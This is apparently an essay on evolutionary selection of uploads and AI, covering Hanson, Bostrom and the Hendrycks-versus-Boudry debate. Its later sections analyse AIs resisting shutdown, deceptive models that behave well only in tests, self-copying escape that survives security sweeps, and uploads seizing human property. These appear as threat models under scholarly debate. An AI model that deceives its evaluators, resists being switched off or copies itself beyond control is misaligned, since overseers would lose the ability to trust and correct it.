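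Hanson argued that although most uploads might refuse such offers, this would make little difference, because a few willing ones could supply the whole market as long as they were too numerous to collude to keep wages up. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of one woman. He expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers' because early uploads would lack good bodies.

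Suppose an upload can earn $50 an hour at first and costs $1 an hour to run, and the wage halves each time the number of copies rises tenfold.

| Copies, as a multiple of the starting number | Hourly wage | Surplus per copy | Total surplus per original upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $49.00 | $49 |
| 10 | $25.00 | $24.00 | $240 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $11.50 | $1,150 |
| 1,000 | $6.25 | $5.25 | $5,250 |
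| 10,000 | $3.13 | $2.13 | $21,250 |
| 100,000 | $1.56 | $0.56 | $56,250 |
| 440,000 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

The wage has to halve about 5.64 times to fall from $50 to $1. Each halving takes a tenfold increase in copies, so their number can grow about 440,000-fold (10 to the power of 5.64). Copying stops there because a new copy could not pay for its own computer. Each copy now earns a fiftieth of the original wage, but total wages have risen 8,800-fold. The result depends heavily on how fast the wage falls. If it halved with every doubling of the number of copies, copying would stop at 50 times the starting number, and total wages would not have risen.

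### Who buys the next copy

Customers set the wage in this example, and an upload that nobody will hire can't pay for its computer, so this much is market selection. In Butler's mill, the owner kept the profit from a good loom and decided whether to buy another, but Hanson's lawyer earns the profit herself and can spend it on another lawyer like her. A type of upload can therefore spread because customers pay more for its work or because it spends a larger share of its pay on copies, and customers don't control that share.

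Both selectors act through the surplus. Buyers determine how much money each type brings in, and whoever keeps that money determines how much of it becomes new copies. (In the replicator equation, buyers affect the profit and the keeper of the surplus sets λ.) Miller and Drexler's programs could already pay for their own copies. Unlike those programs, uploads start with human tastes for comfort, leisure and children, which cost money, so selection acts on their tastes as well as their work.

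Hanson thought evolution had little chance to change human values at present, because the world changes much faster than people reproduce. Uploads would reproduce as fast as factories could build computers for them, and a copy would inherit its parent's values almost perfectly. He expected evolution to favour values that gave a lineage of copies the highest long-term return on its money.

Suppose that two types of upload start in equal numbers and do equally good work, and that each grows in proportion to what it spends on copies. The first type spends its whole surplus on copies, while the second spends a tenth on leisure and the rest on copies. By the time the wage has fallen to $1, the first type has grown about 700,000-fold and the second about 182,000-fold, so the first makes up 79% of the population. The second type survives but no longer has a surplus to spend on leisure.

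A copied mind does worse if it insists on leisure that costs a tenth of its wage, however low the wage is, because it then needs to earn $1.11 an hour to cover its costs. The frugal type keeps copying itself until the wage falls below that, and the leisured type dies out even though its customers had no complaints about its work.

Selection would not necessarily favour misery, because the same leisure would pay for itself if it made a worker more than 11% more productive. Hanson expected uploads to give up only "frills" that did not pay for themselves. He also thought uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would lose out in the long run, since they would spend money on copies that did not earn enough. Children would be a poor investment, because an adult copy can start work at once. Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might have a small chance of earning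 a fortune but otherwise run out of money and be evicted from its computer. Uploads who regarded eviction as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much would take that gamble, and their lineages would profit.

Now suppose that both types work all the time, but investors own one type and pay themselves half of its surplus as dividends. The minds that own themselves spend their whole surplus on copies. When copying stops, the investor-owned minds make up about a thousandth of the population. If the investors reinvest everything, the two types grow at the same rate, and ownership affects only who benefits.

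Investors might also have fewer scruples about copying uploads than the uploads themselves. If every upload owned itself and refused to make copies that would earn less than $5 an hour, copying would stop when there were about 2,100 times as many uploads as at the start. An investor who did not need the upload's consent would keep copying until the wage fell to $1 an hour.

Hanson expected investors to speed up the evolution of values by looking for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay their loans. This breeder selection favors the same minds as blind competition, because a mind that will work hard for very little would appeal to investors and would also spread without them.

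### Clans and their contracts

In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls uploads "ems", short for emulations, and expects wages to fall almost as far as in his earlier work. With about 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of what the hardware and utilities cost. Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear, since the most able em is as easy to copy as any other. In a passage reprinted on Econlib, he infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

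The main change to the mechanism is the *clan*, all the copies of one original human. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In 1994 he mentioned that a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, and the table shows why it would want to. If a single clan supplied the whole market, its total surplus would be greatest at about 134,000 times the starting number, when the wage was $1.43. Each copy after that would cost the rest of the clan more in lost wages than it brought in. A clan with equally good rivals couldn't limit its numbers like this, because its rivals would fill the jobs it left open.

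In an exchange with readers on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained how a clan could stop its members from undercutting one another. The clan pays for training and marketing and takes a contractual share of each copy's wages, so a copy can't accept a job that pays bare subsistence. One reader objected that a copy facing deletion has nothing to lose by breaking the contract, and that a single defector willing to work for less would eliminate the margin. Hanson answered that clans without such contracts could not recover their fixed costs and would go bankrupt.

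He explains why clans would want the contracts but doesn't show that they could enforce them. The reader's case also has a gap, because a defector still needs someone to rent it a computer and someone to hire it, and a court could penalize both. If the contracts hold, the clan keeps the surplus and selection acts mainly on clans, so a single copy matters very little. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work. These are temporary copies that end or retire after a task that often takes an hour. A spur leaves no copies of its own, just as a worker ant leaves no offspring, but its clan may prosper because of it.

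How far wages stay above subsistence matters a good deal to the ems. In a review, Bayesian Investor (2016) asked whether "somewhat close" to subsistence meant 50% or 1% above it, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%.

However, Hanson argues in the *Overcoming Bias* post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that high wages would tempt many people to copy ems secretly and force them to work, for example if an em cost $10 a year to create and the market wage were $100. To stop them, inspectors would have to examine every object that might contain a computer. He prefers to let wages fall until there is little profit in slavery. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, still expected a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, because most people, and therefore their laws, would not regard ems as human (Caplan 2016).

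### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University, took the economics of uploading from Hanson's 1994 paper and asked in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) whether competition would leave anything worth having. He wanted to undermine the belief that evolution can be relied on to make things better, not to predict that nothing worth having would remain. He argued that evolution's record so far is weak evidence for that belief, because even if life nearly always died out early, anyone able to look back would be on a planet where it had survived.

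In the scenario Bostrom called "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads learn to separate parts of their minds and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent arithmetic from a specialist firm, later rent language, and finally hire an "executive-module" to scan its goals and run its affairs. Parts built to a common standard work with more partners, so they earn more. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to those who buy these services. Eventually there may be no conscious minds left, only a rich and intricate economy with nobody to benefit from it. Eliot's narrator had imagined a planet like that, and Bostrom described how economic competition could produce one.

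Bostrom conceded that this route might not be possible. A module for mathematics might work well only if it were fitted to a particular module for language, in which case the most efficient unit could be roughly the size of a human mind. He saw no good reason to be confident of this. Hanson is more confident, as he expects brains to be too complex for anyone to reorganize them much during the em era. Ems would therefore probably keep all the major human capacities, though perhaps with less interest in art, sex or parenthood.

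A decline in that kind of interest is a step towards the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Here the minds stay conscious, but humour, friendship, games and love become rare because they no longer help anyone to multiply. The minds are left with drab, repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom considered the objection that evolution has produced a great deal of apparently useless display. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can survive with, so it is a sign of health, and human art and wit may have spread in a similar way. But uploads would not need to attract mates to reproduce. They could also prove their qualities by letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as a borrower today shows a lender bank statements instead of an expensive watch. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the destruction of wealth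 by which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige.

Bostrom also distinguished two senses of "outcompeted", which correspond to the two versions of the leisured upload. Minds that keep their consciousness and their pastimes might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of a growing population. He called even the milder outcome a disaster, because the winners would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. That judgment depends on how much weight one gives to lives that might have existed. Somebody who cares only about the people already alive and their descendants could accept a shrinking share.

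### Changing what pays

Bostrom saw only two ways to avoid these outcomes. The first was to prevent minds that care only about multiplying from ever appearing, but he thought this hopeless. Checking each copy against the original would stop copying errors, but minds also change as they learn and combine with others. In any case, some people alive now would copy themselves without limit if they could.

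Alternatively, Bostrom suggested changing which kinds of mind are profitable, by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds that people value. In the earlier example, a 10% tax on the frugal type's wages would remove its advantage over the type that insists on leisure, since both would then break even at $1.11. The aim would not be to eliminate all other minds. Robots without feelings could even own property and still leave everyone better off, if they added more to the total than they took.

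Bostrom gave several reasons why it might not be enough for people who value art and friendship to pay for them themselves. Their values might drift over time, and more productive rivals might steal from them or get laws changed in the rivals' favour. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want minds with these values to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so nobody pays.

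A country that imposed the tax alone would grow more slowly than one that did not, so selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine, an alliance, or even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. He admitted that a singleton might make a permanent global tyranny more likely, and he left open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now.

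The weak point of this argument is the claim that a singleton is necessary. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists ways the future might avoid subsistence incomes. One is defences so strong that a nation could limit its own population and keep everyone else out. Such a nation would fall behind the others in size, but it wouldn't have to give up its way of life. In the discussion below the list, Hanson replied that this might keep the typical income high in those nations but not in the world as a whole. So whether a singleton is necessary depends on whether slow growers can defend themselves, and on whether the goal is to preserve a good way of life somewhere or to make it the usual one.

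### Life at subsistence

Hanson agrees that incomes will eventually fall to near subsistence unless strong central control prevents it, but he is much less troubled by this than Bostrom. In the *Overcoming Bias* post *This is the Dream Time*, he writes that our distant descendants will be "basically happy". In 1994 he had argued that an upload who chooses many poor copies over one rich one is like a parent who prefers the expense of children to a life of leisure.

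*The Age of Em* adds that subsistence would be more comfortable for an em than it has been for most humans. Ems might work twelve hours a day, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson also points out that productive people tend to be happier, so competition might favour happy minds.

The ems' own approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hanson's mechanism selects for it. If only those who value life "even when life is hard or short" get copied, a survey of ems will find that they value their lives. That doesn't make them wrong, and evolution presumably gave humans their attachment to life in much the same way. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also warns readers not to judge such a worker's happiness by whether they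 themselves would be happy to work constantly and never see their families again.

Caplan raised a different objection in a review on Econlib (2016). He accepted that the comforts Hanson describes are possible, but argued that an owner might do better by threatening to take them away. Employers rarely use pain today because workers would quit, he argued, and a captive em could not. Hanson replied, in an exchange Caplan published on Econlib (2016), that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of the world's few hundred most productive people by torturing them. Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly, though this one case can't show that they would have been slower without the fear. Hanson's optimism depends heavily on ems being free to refuse, since his comparison with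 parents makes sense only if the upload chooses the copies.

### Humans who own capital

Uploads would drive down the wages of ordinary humans as well as their own. Hanson argued in 1994 that most humans could still be better off, because total wealth would rise. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year from her job and $10,000 from investments. If her wage fell to nothing and her investment income grew tenfold, she would have twice her old income without working. A neighbour who earned $50,000 from a job and owned nothing would be left with no income.

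What she owns matters too. When the wage in the table reaches $1, all of it goes to running costs, so the income goes to the owners of the computers, power stations and land. Loans to uploads also pay well while wages are still above that level. Hanson advised people to spread their savings widely, and he hoped that financial institutions would let them exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He expected some people to ignore this advice and later demand that politicians rescue them. In that case he preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, although he noted that the tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

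All of this assumes that uploads keep respecting human property. Hanson compared the danger to short people rising up to kill tall people. Short people don't do this, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live among humans and use the same banks and courts, and he warned that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise. In *The Age of Em*, humans resemble retirees, whom working people rarely rob or kill. Humans' share of the world's wealth falls, but the amount they own grows quickly.

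Caplan replied on Econlib that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly a hundred generations. Hanson answered on Econlib that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan invented the 0.5% figure, and his calculation gives every generation the same risk, although institutions that have lasted for fifty generations may be sturdier than new ones. His point about speed is harder to answer. The typical em in Hanson's book runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a pension that has to last a human thirty years would have to survive 30,000 years of em politics, as ems experience time.

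Caplan himself did not expect the revolt, because he thought ems would mostly be copies of humble workaholics, selected so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat. But in Hanson's scenario, investors look for minds that will repay their loans, and they would have less reason to care about docility once most lenders were ems.

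## Hendrycks and his critics: does competition between AI firms count as natural selection?

Caplan thought selection would make copied minds docile. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks came to nearly the opposite view of the AI that companies were starting to sell. He argued that competition among firms and governments is a form of natural selection, that it favours AIs over humans, and that it will tend to make the successful AIs selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely as a reply. They think AI is still being domesticated, and that a competitive market can breed docile AIs much as people have bred docile dogs.

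Most people who expect AI to seek power rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on an AI reasoning this way. If AIs that resist being switched off last longer, there will be more of them, whatever their goals are.

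### The step from competition to selfishness

Hendrycks's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Companies and governments must adopt the most effective agents, and supervise them less and less, or rivals that do so will overtake them.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. The usual exceptions, such as helping relatives and trading favours, will not protect people from AIs that are unrelated to them and no longer need them.
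4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish. If they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

The first premise is as easy to accept for AI as for tractors. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data. Hendrycks compares AI with web browsers, where Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome. But a product can meet the conditions without becoming selfish, as Chrome did when people switched to it largely because it worked better.

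So the argument depends on what makes an agent effective. Hendrycks says that fewer scruples make an agent more effective by giving it more options. He imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law, and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that helps.

Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company an extra $10, inspectors catch one violation in 20, and the fine is $100. The expected fine is $5, so an unscrupulous agent gains $5 per violation on average. If the government raises the fine to $400, the expected fine becomes $20, but the unscrupulous agent can start obeying the rule. It then does as well as an agent that would never have broken it, and it is still willing to break the next rule. The scrupulous agent does better only if the unscrupulous one misjudges its chances of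 being caught, or if customers pay more for an agent they can trust.

In another of his examples, one AI is easy to switch off after the sale, while another has become so entangled in daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off. The second will probably last longer. A buyer who foresaw this might have chosen the first, but many buyers don't look that far ahead.

Hendrycks also defines "selfish" very broadly, as any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless has often behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no concept of a human. The definition would also cover tractors that replaced horses. Market competition could easily produce a lot of this selfishness, but that alone doesn't show that it will produce AIs that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched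 off, which are the traits that make his conclusion alarming.

In an appendix, Hendrycks considers the objection that AIs undergo artificial selection, not natural selection, because people do the selecting. He replies that the people nominally in control mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect the competition more than their values. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The argument about competition is the stronger of the two, and it is essentially Butler's point about the mill owners and their looms.

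### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal sense of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind, or unguided, selection.

To explain the difference, they borrow a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals are copied and how far their success depends on their own features and not on luck. Paradigm cases score highly on most of them. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating. Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the paradigm:

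| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation, recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and older products |
| Who does the selecting | Nobody | Developers, buyers, regulators |

Some departures from the paradigm, such as borrowing between lineages and large steps, are not reassuring because they can make evolution faster. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages. Yet bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and this helps them become resistant to antibiotics sooner, because they need not wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI might similarly work out which abilities it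 lacked and find code that supplied them.

Boudry and Friederich care most about who does the selecting, and their main example is dogs. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people often dies or leaves no offspring. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them. People also decided which AI models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

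Boudry and Friederich say that whether to call animal breeding natural selection is a dispute about words, and the same is true of competition between AI firms. But their distinction doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, whose point was that competition also selects among the breeders, which here are the firms. Suppose that nine careful AI firms grow by 20% a year and one careless firm, which started at the same size, grows by 30% because it skips safety tests. The careless firm has 10% of the market at first, 20% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 55% after thirty. This happens even though people deliberately chose every model in the market and most of them were careful. The important question is whether carelessness really does help a firm grow, which has to be settled by evidence.

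### Airliners, reactors and exhaust fumes

Boudry and Friederich use two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power, to argue that competition need not erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines advertise their safety records, and one that neglects safety can lose its reputation or its business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting the accidents. Some analysts think its safety rules have become excessive.

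Hendrycks uses aviation too, but as an argument for regulation. He notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years under a regulator that must approve new aircraft, and he wants something similar for AI. He says aviation's rules "are written in blood", meaning that they followed accidents, and that AI regulators should not wait for accidents before acting. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation, along with better engineering, so the two sides agree on much of the history but disagree about how far it applies to AI.

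The two examples support different conclusions. Passengers have reason to care about crashes, and crashes make the news, so customers can reward a safe airline. Electricity is the same whether it comes from a safe reactor or a dangerous one, and most households can't choose which reactor supplies them. The nuclear record is therefore mainly evidence about regulation and engineering rather than about what customers select for.

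Cars show both effects. Boudry and Friederich mention that competition has made cars safer, and the people who buy a car are usually inside it when it crashes. Hendrycks's example is Volkswagen, which installed software that cut an engine's emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. The market rewarded safety, which buyers could judge and would suffer without, but it did not stop the cheating, which drivers couldn't see and which mostly harmed other people. Some AI failures resemble crashes, such as a coding agent that deletes its owner's files. Others are more like exhaust fumes, because they mostly harm people other than the buyer, in ways the buyer can't see.

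Boudry and Friederich concede two important differences between AI and these older technologies. The first is that AI has a far wider range of uses. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant, and design against each, but nobody can do this for a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or seize computing resources for itself. The second is that even AI's developers don't fully understand how it produces its results. Breeders were in the same position before genetics, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

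They argue that neither difference gives selfish AIs an advantage, because a system with many uses has to satisfy many selectors, and a breeder who doesn't understand an animal can still choose a gentle one. This is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about whether AI will be safe, because something can be harmful without being selfish, as the poisonous potato was.

Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated machines are not necessarily safe, since an army that kept only its most lethal systems would be domesticating them. They quote a more extreme scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military encloses ten thousand square miles and fills them with millions of robots fighting for control of a factory, where the winners can make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich consider this truly Darwinian and expect it to produce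 machines that would resist being switched off. But people would have built the wall and the factory, and could presumably stop the contest. Control over reproduction is therefore not enough to make selection harmless, because the danger also depends on what a machine must do to reproduce.

### Deceptive models

People can breed for honesty only if they can tell which models are honest. A model that knew how its developers were judging it might behave well until release and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish model with this awareness would try to subvert its own domestication. But they say this doesn't explain how the model became selfish, because it must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For the process to be Darwinian, deception would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they saw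 no compelling reason to expect that. Deception could still cause other kinds of catastrophe. They set these aside as not Darwinian, though they admit that the distinction would be little consolation to the victims.

Natural selection does not require a trait to have a purpose before it spreads, so the charge of circularity is not decisive. EURISKO's rule H59 raised its rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries, without any selfish intention. Training might similarly produce, by accident, a version of a model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

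Their demand for a gradual build-up is harder to meet. Suppose that half of all candidate versions of a model always behave well, 1% are deceptive and behave well only in tests, and the rest fail the tests. Discarding the failures raises the deceptive share to about 2%. If new versions resemble the old ones, further rounds of the same tests leave the share there, because honest and deceptive versions pass equally often. The share grows further only if deception earns a higher score, for example if a model loses points for admitting that it couldn't finish a task. How often real tests reward deception is an empirical question that a definition of natural selection can't settle.

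Boudry has since taken a firmer position. He thinks apparent deception in language models comes mostly from their ability to continue a story, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that real deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, as a moth's mimicry serves its genes, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes Eric Drexler, Miller's co-author in 1988, who now points out that developers select parameters and training methods, not whole systems struggling to survive.

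That last claim seems too strong. Developers decide what to continue partly by how a model performs with users and in tests, so a model's habit of seeming more helpful than it is can affect what they keep. Boudry replies that exposure works against deception, because laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving people. He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that companies now compete to make better-behaved models, which score higher on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend). These scores are good evidence about ordinary misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about deception, because a deceptive model that could recognize the tests would score well too.

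### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They consider systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They separate *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems selfish copying reliably produces cheats and parasites, even among very simple programs such as those in Tierra.

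This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, and it separates them from Hendrycks. They think AI is getting close to uncontrolled evolution, but they don't hold that market competition already counts as such. They also think breeding is less safe than the comparison with animals suggests.

Their main reason is that animal breeders have mostly selected for traits, such as better wool, that have nothing to do with control. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

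In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Programmers have spent decades making them stronger, and they now beat every human player without being any harder to control. He is right that skill need not bring a desire for dominance. But a chess program's skill is useful only for playing chess. An agent that looks for security flaws in software is practising a skill that could help it get out of the computer it runs on, so becoming more able can make it harder to control even if it gains no new motives.

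Müller and colleagues also objected that Boudry and Friederich presuppose centralized control. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform might then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with more breeders. Medieval crops and dogs came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious, and this variety made it less likely that all lineages would develop in the same direction. He compares addictive AI to cigarettes, a harmful product that people designed on purpose.

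Calling such products domesticated rather than selfish doesn't change the harm they do, so this part of the dispute is mostly about words. His claim that many breeders select for different traits could be more substantive, but whether they do depends on what they want. Dog owners wanted hunters, herders and lapdogs, but if most buyers of AI agents want something that works for longer with less supervision, their separate choices would favor the same traits.

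The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system that improves its own coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a changed version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think that it is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that it mainly ranks its agents by two sets of programming problems that people chose. On that evidence he is right. Although the system produces much of the variation, its designers still control selection by deciding what counts as success, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

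### Escape and eradication

Both sides think an AI that copied itself in the wild would be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues liken attempts to control such an AI to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind. Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program include ten of a variant that a security tool can't detect, and each sweep by the tool deletes 999 of every 1,000 ordinary copies. After one sweep, about 1,000 ordinary copies remain and the variant makes up 1% of the total. After a second, about one ordinary copy remains and the variant makes up 91%.

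Boudry expects some AIs to escape eventually, by accident or through malice, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a truly disastrous outcome, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but says that feral AIs, unlike those hunters, would have to compete with well-behaved AIs on the human side. This defence depends on the well-behaved AIs being about as capable as the feral ones and staying on the human side.

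Biology offers some support for each position. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, says that domestication can leave an organism less able to thrive in nature, but that many domesticated species have returned to the wild. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them, and are more likely to lick a person than to bite one. By analogy, an escaped AI might at first behave much as its developers had trained it to, and lose those habits only if they slowed its copying.

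### Failures too rare to find

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he said that estimates had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, they argued, breeders will be able to judge them only by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

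The arithmetic supports them. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. Once the model handles 100 million requests a day, the failure occurs about 100 times a day.

Boudry grants that testers will probably see only behaviour, and that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that opacity makes selection blind. It is a weaker answer to the worry about rare failures, because a flaw that a developer misses is released in every copy of the model at once, rather than producing a single dangerous dog.

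Müller and colleagues also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accepted that evolution did not produce these abilities, but said the abilities would make it possible to move to the ecosystem scenario. Further experiments can show how reliable the abilities are outside the laboratory, whatever one calls the selection that led to them.

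The two sides spent too much effort on a remark in the original paper about "a kind of Wuhan moment", because we learn nothing more about AI by clearing up their misunderstanding over the analogy. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that people knew how such diseases arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

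### How much caution

Even if both sides accept the same facts, they still disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, writing that when experts' opinions range as far as the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome in that range.

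Boudry replies that the principle ignores what is lost by not using a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power, and for the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He accepts that a narrower rule might apply to irreversible catastrophes, but he doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to say what an AI would want.

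His examples are a fair warning against acting on the worst case without weighing the downsides. They are a weaker objection to the Rio wording, which already asks for cost-effective measures. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, which would have few downsides because few people have a legitimate use for them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a much more demanding recommendation, that centralized human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would rule out open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Hendrycks's remedy is broader still, because he regards competition itself as the source of the danger and wants companies and countries to cooperate until the competitive pressure is gone. Whether people classify market competition as natural selection therefore affects how much they think needs to change.

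Even the narrow ban requires somebody to decide which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They propose assessing whether a system:

- copies itself or starts new instances;
- passes on prompts, memories, tools or code;
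- has ways of varying them;
- faces selection, whether from tests, markets or attempts to remove it;
- can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Developers of high-impact systems would keep records of each system's ancestry and would have to meet certain conditions before releasing it. For example, the system could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests its developers had specified in advance.

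Rana and Singh call for thresholds but give no numbers, and their five properties apply to a wide range of systems. A commercial coding assistant has all five if it saves notes for later sessions, rewrites its own instructions, competes for customers, uses the internet and starts temporary copies of itself to divide up a large job. It is still a product that a company sells and can withdraw. The condition about cloud computing is a more useful test, because an agent that can't obtain computers for itself still depends on somebody who can stop paying for them.

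## Commercial AI models: who decides which ones continue

An AI agent that can't rent its own computers depends on somebody who can stop paying for them. Commercial models depend on several such people. Developers decide which models to train and which to withdraw, customers decide what to buy, and investors cover the losses. In June 2026 the US government also intervened, forcing a leading model off the market three days after its release.

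### A population of a few dozen

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and very few firms make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The article also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and gives DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese examples. Counting a few more Chinese firms would not raise the total much above these eight.

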